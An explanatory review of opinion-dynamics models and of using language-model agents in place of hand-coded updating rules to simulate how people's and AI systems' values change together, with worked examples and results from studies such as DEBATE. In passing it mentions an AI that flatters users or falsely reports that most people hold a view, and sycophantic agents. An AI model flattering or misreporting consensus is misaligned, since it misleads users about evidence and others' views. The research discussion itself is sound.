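# Language-model agents in place of hand-coded belief-updating rules in simulations of human–AI value change

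## Updating rules, language-model agents and human–AI value change

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents interact, letting researchers observe how the whole group behaves. Social scientists use these models to study opinion dynamics, or how people's views change as they hear the views of others. Most of the models represent an opinion as a number, such as 0 for full rejection of a claim and 1 for full acceptance. An updating rule then sets each agent's next opinion based on its current one and what it has just heard. From the 1950s on, modellers usually wrote this rule by hand as a short equation. Since 2023, researchers have also used a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to simulate each person and generate the change of opinion.

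In *Models of Social Influence*, their review of opinion dynamics, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) use the word "opinion" for beliefs (how fast do cars go on this highway?), attitudes (is that speed a good thing?) and behaviour (how fast do I drive?). The term can also cover values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat a person's values as a point in a space with several dimensions, so they can use the equations of opinion dynamics to study how the values of people and their AI assistants might change together.

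### Three updating rules

The earliest models took their cue from laboratory experiments on conformity. They assumed that two people who interact each move toward the other by some constant fraction of the distance between them. The best-known version is the DeGroot model, which M. H. DeGroot published in 1974. Write $x_i(t)$ for the opinion of person $i$ in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that person $i$ gives to the opinion of person $j$. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. The rule is

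$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they see, including their own. Opinions usually draw together until the group agrees. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) gives a simple sufficient condition for agreement: for any two members, there is somebody to whom both give some weight. Agreement fails when the group consists of separate circles whose members give no weight to anyone outside their own circle.

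Real communities often stay divided even though their members talk to each other. In 1964 Robert Abelson, who had worked on averaging models, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to make a model produce two lasting camps.

One answer is that people never quite let go of where they started. The Friedkin–Johnsen model combines averaging with a lasting attachment to one's initial opinion:

$$x_i(t+1)=s_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

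The number $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is the person's susceptibility, the weight given to others' opinions relative to the person's own initial opinion. At $s_i=1$ the formula reduces to DeGroot's, and at $s_i=0$ the person never changes. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), who set out the approach in *Social influence and opinions*, explained the attachment to the initial opinion by outside conditions, such as a person's own characteristics, that shape that opinion and keep acting in every later round, so the attachment need not mean that the person is stubborn.

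When some people stay attached to their initial opinions, the group reaches agreement only if those people already agreed at the start. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start with opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. With the same weights and no attachment, all four would end at 75, the opinion of the one person who gives no weight to anyone else.

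The other common answer is that people stop listening to those who disagree with them too much. This is bounded confidence, which, according to Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, Hegselmann and Krause on one side and Deffuant and colleagues on the other presented independently in 2000. In Hegselmann and Krause's version each person takes the plain average of all opinions that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their own:

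$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad N_i(t)=\{\,j:\ |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $N_i(t)$ is the set of people whom person $i$ still takes seriously, and $|N_i(t)|$ is its size. In Deffuant's version, people meet in pairs and move closer only if their opinions are already within $\varepsilon$ of each other. A wide threshold leads to consensus, as in the older models, while a narrow one splits the group into clusters that no longer affect each other, with more clusters as the threshold narrows. Because who influences whom now depends on the opinions themselves, the matrix methods used to solve the other two models no longer apply, and Hegselmann and Krause did much of their analysis by simulation.

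None of these rules can move an opinion outside the group's initial range. Flache and colleagues describe another family of models, in which people who differ too much push each other away and opinions can become more extreme. The DeGroot, Friedkin–Johnsen and bounded-confidence rules are still the standard ones, and researchers mostly use them when comparing equations with language models.

### Four people and one AI

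A small example shows how much the choice of updating rule matters. Four people who never speak to each other hold opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 on a question of value. Each round, they consult an AI that has learned all four opinions and tells each of them the average, 0.5.

| Assumed human rule | Opinions after one round | Opinions in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot: move a tenth of the way to the AI | 0.05, 0.14, 0.86, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
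| Friedkin–Johnsen: half weight to the AI, half to one's initial opinion | 0.25, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75 |
| Bounded confidence: ignore opinions more than 0.2 away | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 |

Under the DeGroot rule the upward and downward moves cancel, so the AI keeps broadcasting 0.5 and everyone's distance from it shrinks by a tenth per round. Less than half of the original distance remains after seven rounds, and less than a hundredth after 44. The four converge even though they never talk to each other, because the AI's average includes everyone's opinion. Moving a tenth of the way toward that average means giving a weight of 0.025 to each of the other three opinions and 0.925 to one's own, which is more than enough for consensus.

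Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, opinions change only in the first round, when their range halves from 1 to 0.5. Under bounded confidence, the AI's opinion is 0.4 from the nearest person's and 0.5 from the furthest person's. Both distances exceed everyone's threshold, so the AI has no effect on anyone's opinion.

The same AI and the same four people thus yield consensus, lasting disagreement or no change at all, depending on the equation. A simulation meant to test whether AI makes people's values more alike could therefore produce any of these answers. Even within one equation, the result can depend on a single number. If the confidence threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.45, and people who listen to the AI move halfway toward it, the two at 0.1 and 0.9 drift to the centre while the two at 0 and 1 stay put. At a threshold of 0.5, all four converge. Flache and colleagues warn that subtle and seemingly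 innocent changes in assumptions can alter predictions profoundly, and they add that the field has too little empirical work to establish which assumptions are right.

### The loop between people and AI

In the example, the AI learned people's opinions and then influenced them. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the general process as people and algorithms continuously influencing each other. Its main case is the recommender system, the software that picks posts, products or routes for a user. A company trains the system on users' choices, the trained system influences what users choose next, and those choices go into the next round of training.

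Human–AI value co-evolution is the version of this loop in which AI systems learn values from people and in turn change the values people hold. Chatbots learn values partly from the human writing they are trained on and partly from people's reactions to their answers. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI in both directions, lists instructions, ratings and rankings as the usual evidence from which developers infer what people value, and notes that these values vary with context and over time. Developers are therefore measuring values that their own product may be changing. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out that developers mistakenly treat people's preferences as if the AI had played no part in forming them, while users mistakenly treat the AI as an objective third party, although some of what it tells them repeats their own views.

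This feedback does not appear in the four-person example because the symmetry of the opinions keeps the AI at 0.5. It appears if the people at 0 and 0.1 ignore the AI while the other two still move a tenth of the way toward it each round. The two flexible people first come down a little from 0.9 and 1. The AI learns their new opinions, its broadcast falls, and they follow it further down. The movement dies out only when the AI and both flexible people reach 0.05, midway between the two who never moved. Nobody designed the AI to favour that side. It accurately averaged everyone's opinions each round, and the result shifted because two users never changed theirs.

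One fear about such loops is lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs or values dominates and is very hard to dislodge. Agreement alone is not lock-in, because a group that agrees can still shift. If the four people have all reached 0.5 under the DeGroot rule and some experience then moves one of them to 1, the average rises to 0.625 and everyone converges on it. Lock-in also requires something that keeps the group from shifting in this way, and whether people resist such shifts depends, again, on how they change their minds.

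Pedreschi and colleagues explain why the loop is hard to measure directly. Data from real platforms typically record what users chose but not the recommendations that came before, and outsiders do not know how often companies retrain their systems. Companies also rarely publish the data. Simulation avoids these obstacles but requires what Pedreschi and colleagues call heavy assumptions. Published models of the loop represent the AI differently. Qiu and colleagues have one AI serving everybody, as in the example, while Tomašev and colleagues give each person an assistant that pulls them toward their own past values. All the published models, however, need some rule for how people update their beliefs.

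### What the language model replaces

A language-model agent is a simulated person whose messages and opinion changes come from a prompted language model. The design goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which filled a small virtual town with twenty-five characters. Each character began as one paragraph of description. The program kept a running record of each character's experiences in plain English and retrieved the most relevant, recent and important entries whenever the character had to act. From time to time, it also had the language model draw general conclusions from the record. The design assumes that language models have absorbed a wide range of human behaviour from their training text. Park and colleagues aimed for believability, and they compare their characters to animated figures in Disney films. A character can be believable to an audience without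 changing its mind as a real person would, and the study addressed only believability.

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) applied the design to opinion dynamics in an early experiment. They mostly used groups of ten agents, in which one agent at a time wrote a tweet and another read it and reacted. The components of their agents have become more or less standard.

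A language-model agent starts with a persona, a description that tells the model whom to play. In Chuang and colleagues' version, the persona gives a name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation and political leaning, plus an initial opinion in words, such as "Initial Belief: Neutral". The agent also has a memory of what it has written and read so far, stored either as a growing list or as a summary that the model keeps rewriting. In each round, the program combines the persona, the memory and any new message into a prompt, the text to which the model responds. The model replies in ordinary prose, as the simulated person reacting to what they have read. Another program then converts the reply into a number so that the researcher can plot opinions over time. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent more briefly as a fixed persona, a changing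 memory and an underlying language model.

Set beside the older equations, the result looks like this:

$$x_i(t+1)=C\big(L(p_i,\ m_i(t),\ \text{messages received})\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the persona, $m_i(t)$ the memory, $L$ the language model and $C$ the conversion to a number. Much of the older model survives. The researcher still decides who hears whom, in what order people speak and what they believe at the start. What has gone is the arithmetic in the middle. Nobody sets a weight $w_{ij}$, a susceptibility $s_i$ or a threshold $\varepsilon$ any more; whatever weight a message carries shows up only in what the language model writes after reading it. And because language models pick their words partly at random, the same person hearing the same messages may answer differently on a second run.

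Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) give the clearest statement of this substitution in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*. They treat the way real people's opinions change as a function whose form is unknown, because it reflects how people think and use language, and they use a language model as a surrogate for it. Each agent is a digital twin, built to imitate a particular Twitter user, and the agents keep the real users' connections. The persona includes scores for credibility, emotional appeal and use of argument in the user's tweets, along with a score for stubbornness. The attachment that Friedkin and Johnsen expressed as a coefficient therefore partly remains, as information given to the language model.

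*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the updating equation with an instruction in the prompt. The agents discussed what kind of person somebody called Noah is, a deliberately empty question. After each round, the program showed an agent the others' messages with the instruction "Combine others' messages with your previous opinions." To imitate the DeGroot model, the researchers gave each agent its own last opinion and the current opinions of the others. To imitate the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they also kept the agent's first opinion in the prompt. The language model then determines how strongly that first opinion limits later changes.

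The word "combine" comes close to an instruction to average, which fits poorly with bounded confidence, where people disregard views too far from their own. But He and colleagues also tell their agents at the outset that they may keep, modify or drop their stance, which leaves them free not to average. We can't know how the language model will reconcile the two instructions until someone runs the simulation.

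The conversion to a number brings in assumptions of its own. He and colleagues use a program that scores the emotional tone of tweets. That is reasonable for Noah, since a warm message about him is a favourable one, but on a question like capital punishment an angry message could come from either side. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, instead compare each post with two reference texts, one for the claim and one against:

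$$z=\mathrm{sim}(\text{post},\ \text{text for})-\mathrm{sim}(\text{post},\ \text{text against})$$

Here "sim" measures how closely two texts agree after a program trained to recognise stances has turned each into a list of numbers. An agent that posts nothing in a period keeps its previous score. Chuang and colleagues use a second language model to give each reply one of five grades from −2 to +2. A shift from, say, 0.4 to 0.5 may mean different things under these procedures, and the five-grade scale cannot record it.

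### Better predictions or hidden assumptions?

There is a decent case for replacing hand-coded rules with language models. In the four-person example the AI says "0.5", and the equations don't represent how it says so. It might offer evidence, flatter the user, or falsely report that most people have come round to the middle view, when nobody in the group holds it. People presumably respond to these things differently. Berjawi and colleagues' main complaint about the classical rules is that they leave out context, framing and emotional tone. A language model at least takes the actual words as input. It can also play a retired teacher and a young libertarian without the researcher inventing a coefficient for each, which matters for values because people's reasons and backgrounds differ so much.

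The case against language-model agents is that their assumptions are harder to inspect and test. Anyone can see the threshold of 0.2 in a hand-coded rule, object to it, try 0.45 instead and see the effect on the outcome within a minute. With a language-model agent, the corresponding assumption is spread over the training data, the persona, the wording of the prompt and the conversion of the reply. No single number controls it, and parts of it are unintended. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) lists sycophancy, an excessive readiness to agree with the user, as a common problem of agents in social simulations, and Probine and colleagues allow in their equations for a bias that comes from the language model rather than the person it plays. Flache and colleagues quote an older maxim of the field that applies here: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't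 explain it." If four such agents all ended at 0.5, that might reflect how people respond to AI, or how agreeable the language model is.

Assumptions about individuals matter even if a simulation is meant only to predict, not to explain. Flache and colleagues distinguish calibration, which means justifying those assumptions from evidence, from validation, which means checking the model's results against data about the thing it represents. A model can match data on group results even if its assumptions about individuals are wrong. Suppose four real people consulted the AI and none of them moved. Bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.2 and the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with a susceptibility of zero both predict that result. If the developer then changes the AI so that it broadcasts 0.15, the people at 0 and 0.1 start to move toward it under bounded confidence but still do not move under zero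 susceptibility. Because the original data fit both rules, the researcher could not have used them to predict the new AI's effect.

Predictions about human–AI value change mostly concern AI systems that do not exist yet and influence that runs for years. Using a language model to simulate the people involved may improve these predictions, or it may only make the assumptions behind them harder to find. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence that the agents change their minds when people do, by about as much, and in response to the same things. Believable conversation and a plausible-looking curve for the group are not enough. Berjawi and colleagues (September 2026) describe validation as a problem that earlier simulations with language models had left unresolved.

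## The pull toward factual answers

The experiment by Chuang and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in 2024, is the usual starting point for work on language-model agents and opinion change. Its simulated people tended to end up at the scientifically correct answer regardless of the persona they were assigned, a problem that later studies have repeatedly encountered.

GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, played all ten agents. Two agents started at each grade of a five-point scale from −2 (strongly negative about a claim) to +2 (strongly positive), so the mean opinion was 0 and the spread, measured as the standard deviation, was 1.49. The program then repeated this exchange 100 times:

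1. It picked two agents at random, a writer and a reader.
2. The writer's prompt asked for a tweet reflecting the agent's honest belief about the claim.
3. The reader's prompt contained the tweet and asked the agent to reason step by step and report its current belief.
4. A second language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, graded the reply, and this grade became the reader's new opinion.
5. The program updated both agents' memories with what they had written or read.

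Only the reader's opinion can change in an exchange, so each agent had about ten chances to change its mind. Three of the researchers graded 100 replies by hand to check step 4. The program matched their majority grade 84% of the time, and its errors were not biased in either direction.

The prompt also told agents that they were alone in a room and could not look anything up, so that the other agents' tweets would be the only source of change. Without this instruction, six of 40 sampled texts included outside material, such as a "fascinating article" that did not exist. With it, such inventions disappeared. But the instruction could not remove what the language model had learned in training, which mattered more than the tweets.

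### Fifteen claims with known answers

The agents discussed five topics from science, five from history and five from common sense, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, whether US astronauts landed on the moon and whether fire is hot. Each topic had a true and a false version, both introduced as "Theory XYZ". A group that settles on the truth should end near +2 on the true version and near −2 on the false one.

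The agents rejected false claims more firmly than they accepted true ones. On false claims, the mean opinion fell from 0 to −1.33 and the spread from 1.49 to 0.60. On true claims, the mean rose only to +0.52, with a spread of 0.66. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model's developers put more effort into training it to refute misinformation than to endorse true statements.

The breakdown by topic fits that suspicion fairly well. Common-sense claims showed almost no asymmetry, with means of −1.16 on false claims and +1.18 on true ones. The gap came from science (−1.70 against +0.60) and history (−1.12 against +0.22), where the false versions include well-known conspiracy theories that a developer would want a chatbot to reject. Developers don't need to train a chatbot to reject false common-sense claims, such as that bicycles have four wheels. The averages are rough because each category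 has only five topics, and the wording may have contributed to the gap, since calling something "Theory XYZ" makes even a true statement sound doubtful. The asymmetry also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Vicuna, an openly available model, the means were −0.38 on false claims and +0.58 on true ones.

Chuang and colleagues ran two baselines to test whether the agents persuade each other of the truth or would have reached it anyway. In one, agents received their personas and initial beliefs but never interacted, and each reported its opinion ten separate times. In the other, the researchers removed the personas as well and asked the language model ten times. The reports tended toward the correct answer even without interaction, so at least part of the movement in the main experiment came from the model and would have occurred without discussion between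 agents.

The researchers then tried skewed starting opinions on global warming. In one run, all ten agents began at +2, agreeing with the claim that it is a hoax. None could look anything up, yet the group ended at a mean of −1.3. None of the three standard equations can produce this result, because they cannot move an opinion outside the group's initial range. The language model's updating rule must also pull opinions toward a position nobody in the group holds. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, likewise found that agents usually reach consensus, but not at the point DeGroot's formula predicts.

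The pull toward factual answers was limited when all ten agents began by strongly rejecting the claim that global warming is real, and they moved only from −2 to −1.2. When two of the ten began on the correct side, the group shifted toward accepting the claim.

### Telling the agents to be biased

A simulation is of little use for studying people who deny climate change if its agents don't hold on to false beliefs. Chuang and colleagues tried to fix this by adding to the prompt a sentence or two about confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's views and discount the rest. The weak version told agents that they tended to accept whatever fitted their existing views and to doubt whatever went against them. The strong version told them to believe only supporting information and dismiss contradictory information completely.

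| Instruction | False claims: final mean | False claims: final spread | True claims: final mean | True claims: final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak confirmation bias | −0.96 | 0.87 | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

The final spread was wider when the instruction was stronger. Chuang and colleagues present this as a replication, because equation-based models also produce more fragmented groups when the modeller builds in more confirmation bias. But the groups started with a spread of 1.49, so a final spread of 1.24 or 1.52 means that the agents mostly kept their initial disagreement. These averages show little sign that discussion created new division.

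Such a prompt can reasonably be called a hand-coded rule written in words. The researcher chooses the psychological mechanism, states it in the prompt and observes its consequences. The strong version closely resembles bounded confidence. Agents dismissed opposing views when told to, which shows that the language model can follow the instruction but gives no evidence that real people discount opposing views to this degree. A modeller would need human data to justify the prompt's wording, just as they would to justify a threshold of 0.2.

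One published reply shows fairly clearly how much the agents depend on the instruction. An agent playing a believer in the hoax theory says that "my confirmation bias may cause me to reinforce my existing belief" and keeps the belief. People with confirmation bias do not usually give it as their reason. The reply, which the grading program scored +2, also affirms the "overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real" a few sentences before calling global warming a government conspiracy.

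A prompt, however, is usually much less exact than an equation. If the agents had followed the strong version of the prompt exactly, those at −1 and +1 might have moved outward after hearing from supporters, but none would have changed sides. If the two neutral agents had also stayed where they were, the mean would have remained at 0 and the spread would have ended between 1.49 and about 1.89. The results for true claims come close to this, but for false claims the mean still fell to −0.90, so the pull toward the correct answer persisted despite an instruction that should have blocked it.

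The same sentence also produces different rules in different models, whereas a threshold written into an equation works the same way on any computer. With a memory that the model keeps summarising, the strong prompt raised the final spread on false claims from 0.75 to 1.33 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.62 to 0.73 for Vicuna. Vicuna's mean, however, moved from −0.38 to +0.49, so its agents became more inclined to accept false claims without becoming much more divided.

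### Questions without a factual answer

All fifteen topics had a known answer, which Chuang and colleagues list among the limits of their study. This limit is serious for human–AI value change because a question such as how much a society should give up to reduce gun violence has no agreed correct answer. A pull toward facts would not affect agents' answers to such questions. If the pull is instead toward the model's own leanings, it should affect those answers too.

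Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues looked for this pull in debates between simulated American partisans in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). They had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, then had agents with these life stories debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, the agents rated from 0 to 10 how serious a problem the topic was. The program kept these ratings out of the conversation so they could not influence what followed. A third participant, the default agent, had no life story beyond the sentence "You are an American", so its opinion served as a measure of the model's own position.

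The default agent stayed where it was, and the partisan agents moved toward it. It leaned toward the Democratic view on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republican agent moved much further. Most of the movement came in the first round. On average, the partisans approached the default agent's position without crossing it, even when the researchers removed that agent from the debate. Where the default agent leaned to neither side, the partisans met near the middle, which ordinary compromise would explain equally well.

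Republicans who debated only other Republicans also became more moderate, and so did Democrats among Democrats. This is hard to explain by compromise. It also differs from the result of Hobolt and colleagues (2023), who put Labour and Conservative supporters in England into groups to discuss government policy and found that discussion among like-minded people increased polarisation.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also changed the model's political position to see whether the agents' views would shift with it. They asked a partisan agent 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and used the 2,000 answers to fine-tune Mistral, a small open model. After training toward a Republican perspective, the default agent's rating of racism as a problem dropped from 8.4 to as little as 0.4, depending on the training method. The debating agents, including the Democrats, kept their original life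 stories but shifted in the direction of the training. This is the study's strongest evidence because the researchers changed only the language model.

Partisans' ratings of climate change still have a factual side. *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) uses a topic without one, the Ship of Theseus. In pairs, 100 agents debated the statement that a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part during a voyage. Each agent held an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and moved one step toward its opponent if it accepted the opponent's argument or one step away if it rejected it. The language model determined only the direction of each step, and the researchers fixed its size by hand.

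When half the agents started on each side, groups using Meta's Llama 3.1 moved to the agreeing side within 20 to 40 rounds, unless the network kept the two camps completely apart. Agents were more likely to be persuaded toward agreement than toward disagreement. Cau and colleagues call this agreement drift and distinguish it from sycophancy, because the agents gave more weight to a partner who endorsed the statement rather than going along with every partner. When 70% of the agents began by strongly disagreeing, however, most of the Llama groups stayed on the disagreeing side. Google's Gemma 3, which the researchers tested with agents who could see the distribution of their neighbours' opinions, drifted more strongly toward agreement.

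Cau and colleagues reversed which camp had the majority, but they did not reverse the statement. If Llama is biased toward saying the ship stays the same, their results can't distinguish that bias from a tendency to agree with any statement. Having the agents also debate the claim that it is a different ship would separate the two, because a tendency to agree would then push opinions toward "different", while a bias about the ship would still push them toward "same".

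### Three pulls that look alike

In the global-warming runs, the correct answer was also the one GPT-3.5 gave without a persona, and after a few rounds it was the majority opinion as well. An agent that adopted it may have been following the facts, the model's own position or the other agents. Researchers cannot tell which from the final consensus, and the distinction matters because the three influences would lead agents to quite different positions on a question of value.

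Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separate some of these influences mathematically. Two agents discuss a statement and rate it from −2 to +2 after each exchange. Leaving aside a term for the influence of the first opinion voiced and the fading of all effects over time, the expected change in an agent's opinion is

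$$\Delta x_i=\alpha\,(x_j-x_i)+\beta\,(\pm b-x_i)+\gamma\,(2-x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's opinion and $x_j$ is its partner's. The first term pulls the agent toward its partner's opinion. The second pulls it toward $b$, the model's own position on the topic, and the third pulls it toward full agreement, which is 2 on the scale, regardless of the statement. The researchers used each statement in a normal and a negated form, which lets them tell the last two terms apart because negation turns $b$ into $-b$ but leaves full agreement at 2.

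The study's twelve topics range from vaccination and the shape of the earth to abortion, free will and whether pizza is better than sushi. In most of the six language models tested, the model's own position had the largest influence, followed by the partner's opinion. Readiness to agree usually had less influence and varied a lot between models. The pull toward the model's own position therefore extends to values and even to tastes, where respect for evidence can't explain it.

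Testing whether agents are pulled toward the facts or toward the model's own position requires a model whose position is wrong. Brockers and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, including misinformation, and the point on which discussions converged shifted with the training. It had also shifted in climate change discussions between Mistral agents after the Republican training by Taubenfeld and colleagues. A pull toward facts should have kept the point of convergence in place in both cases. It seems best to treat the factual pull as a special case of the pull toward the model's own position, on topics where training has made that position correct.

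Researchers can isolate the influence of other agents by comparing a discussion with a matched run in which each agent hears from no one else. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made this comparison with GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions on which a group of five agents had disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to a peer's answer once the agents saw their peers' choices. Of these switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

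Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents somewhat favored correct answers, but the number of peers giving an answer mattered more, so a majority could lead agents away from the facts. Adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's original answer, agents with a wrong answer adopted a correct one from a peer about 33% of the time, while agents with a correct answer gave it up for a wrong one about 24% of the time. In a test where the researchers chose the peers' answers, agents were right 14% of the time when one peer in four had the correct answer and 89% of the time when three did.

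Newer models show both influences on questions of policy. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. On a scale from −1 to +1, the initial spread of opinions was 0.47. Among agents played by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the spread fell to 0.16 after discussion and to 0.14 when they answered the same survey repeatedly without discussion, so the narrowing is not evidence of persuasion. Among agents played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the spread rose to 0.60 without discussion but fell to 0.34 with it.

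The results changed when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the agents more firmly committed personas. Without discussion, every agent in all five models tested stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on their assigned side, while the GPT-4.1 agents remained split into two camps. A firm persona can therefore suppress the pull toward the model's own position and still leave the agent open to influence from its peers. The researchers note that agents in the runs without discussion also wrote no statements, so hearing others may not explain the whole difference. Testing a single agent without discussion can't predict how a group will behave. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify a model's bias, create a new one or overturn the original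 preference, depending on how many agents take part.

In a simulation of human–AI value change, confusing these pulls could produce a false result. Take the four people from the earlier example, with opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and an AI that truthfully broadcasts their average. Suppose a language model whose own position is 0.8 plays the four people. In each round, everyone moves a tenth of the way toward the AI's broadcast and another tenth toward 0.8. Moving toward the average does not change the average, so only the model's own position determines where the group goes. The average climbs from 0.5 to about 0.66 after seven rounds and eventually reaches 0.8, with all four people in agreement. A researcher would see people and AI moving to 0.8 together and could easily report that the AI had changed their values, even though the four would also have ended at 0.8 with the AI switched off.

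### Real people also converge on facts

A simulation can be realistic when its people end up believing the truth. Most people accept that bicycles have two wheels, and a simulation in which they stayed divided over it would be a bad one. Some of the starting beliefs in the experiment by Chuang and colleagues are also stranger than the final ones. The personas leave a blank for the claim, so a non-profit manager with a master's degree in sociology can begin as a firm believer that fire is cold. No human group holds such views, and it is not obvious how such a person would react to a tweet.

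The reply works less well for global warming. Plenty of real people think it is a hoax, and those who change their minds usually do so because of something they have heard or experienced. The ten agents all started out believing it was a hoax and read only each other's tweets, yet they ended up rejecting that belief. A real person might also abandon a belief after thinking it over alone, but it would be remarkable for a whole group to do so within about ten tweets each, and the English discussion groups are evidence against it.

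When simulated agents change their views on contested values, the change can't be explained as movement toward a factual answer. Some human groups do reach agreement about immigration or racism, but no fact would explain why simulated Republicans should keep moving toward the view of an agent told only to be an American. That agent's view also changes when somebody retrains the model.

Only a direct comparison can settle how far and how fast human groups converge on the same questions. Even if the agents matched human groups on average, the simulation would still lack the people who hold out. A simulation that begins with ten climate-change deniers and soon has few left can't be used to study why denial lasts, however accurate the final opinions are.

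## How simulated opinion changes compare with real people's

A fair comparison needs real and simulated people who start from the same opinions, discuss the same question and answer the same survey afterwards. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected such data from 2,788 US residents, and they know of no earlier dataset built for this purpose. The 2023 experiment in which agents drifted toward the scientifically correct answer, also led by Chuang, had no human groups to compare with the simulated ones.

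### Four strangers and their digital twins

The researchers sorted the participants into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 statements chosen because Americans disagree about them, such as "Angels are real" or "Euthanasia can be justified". Each person first rated the statement privately from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and explained why. Each person was then paired with a different group member in each of three rounds. In every round, both partners wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. After the last round, each person privately rated the statement again.

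Every participant also had a digital twin. Its persona covered age, education, income, religion, politics and more, and its memory began with the person's first rating, explanation and post. In the main test, the twins wrote everything after that themselves, so they reacted to one another's messages. In an easier version, each twin saw what the real people had written so far and wrote only the next message.

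To measure convergence, the researchers compare a group's spread of opinions (again the standard deviation) before and after the discussion:

$$\Delta SD=SD_{\text{end}}-SD_{\text{start}}$$

A negative value means that the group's opinions moved closer together. Over-convergence is how far the twins' value falls below that of the people they imitate. In a group with opinions of 1, 2, 5 and 6, the spread falls by about 0.28 if the person at 1 moves to 2 and nobody else moves.

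In the 132 groups held back for testing, the spread of people's private opinions fell by 0.10. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, simulated the same groups, the spread fell by 0.34. The extra 0.24 equals almost one more step of the kind just described in every group. After the model was fine-tuned on conversations from other groups, the spread in its simulations fell by 0.06, slightly less than in the human groups. The table shows similar results for two other small models, with the figure after fine-tuning second in each pair.

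| Change in spread | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, private | −0.10 | −0.34 → −0.06 | −0.58 → −0.08 | −0.48 → −0.22 |
| New groups, public | −0.08 | −0.18 → −0.11 | −0.33 → −0.14 | −0.35 → −0.12 |
| New topics, private | −0.08 | −0.47 → −0.12 | −0.67 → −0.30 | −0.62 → −0.20 |
| New topics, public | −0.11 | −0.10 → −0.08 | −0.46 → −0.26 | −0.56 → −0.25 |

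The public figures, which come from the first and third posts, are much less certain than they look. In new groups, the human change was −0.08 (standard error 0.17) and the untuned Llama's was −0.18 (standard error 0.14), so the gap between them is smaller than either error. These errors are probably overstated, because the calculation treats the start and end of a discussion as separate samples even though they come from the same people. But on new topics, the untuned Llama's public posts did not over-converge at all. The private ratings and the other two models are better evidence.

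The private result held up in several checks. A language model had graded the stance of the texts, so the researchers had humans grade a sample of 20 groups. With human grading, the private figures were −0.11 for people and −0.33 for the language-model agents. The effect also remained when the researchers made the language model's word choice more or less random. In a subset of 39 groups, the average distance between two members' private opinions rose by 0.02 among people and fell by 0.44 among their language-model twins. People in that subset also shifted toward disagreeing with the statement by an average of 0.36 points, while their twins shifted 0.14 points toward agreeing.

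### What fine-tuning repaired

For Llama, the fine-tuning used 17,057 examples, each pairing what a twin would have known at some moment with the message the real person wrote next. People mostly stick to their views in these messages, and the model learned to do the same without any instruction to be stubborn.

One participant started at 1 on the rating scale, certain that news organizations report badly on government leaders because billionaires own them. The untuned twin talked with three strangers, said it had changed its mind, and ended at 6, certain that news organizations do well. The fine-tuned twin ended at 1 and still objected to billionaire ownership.

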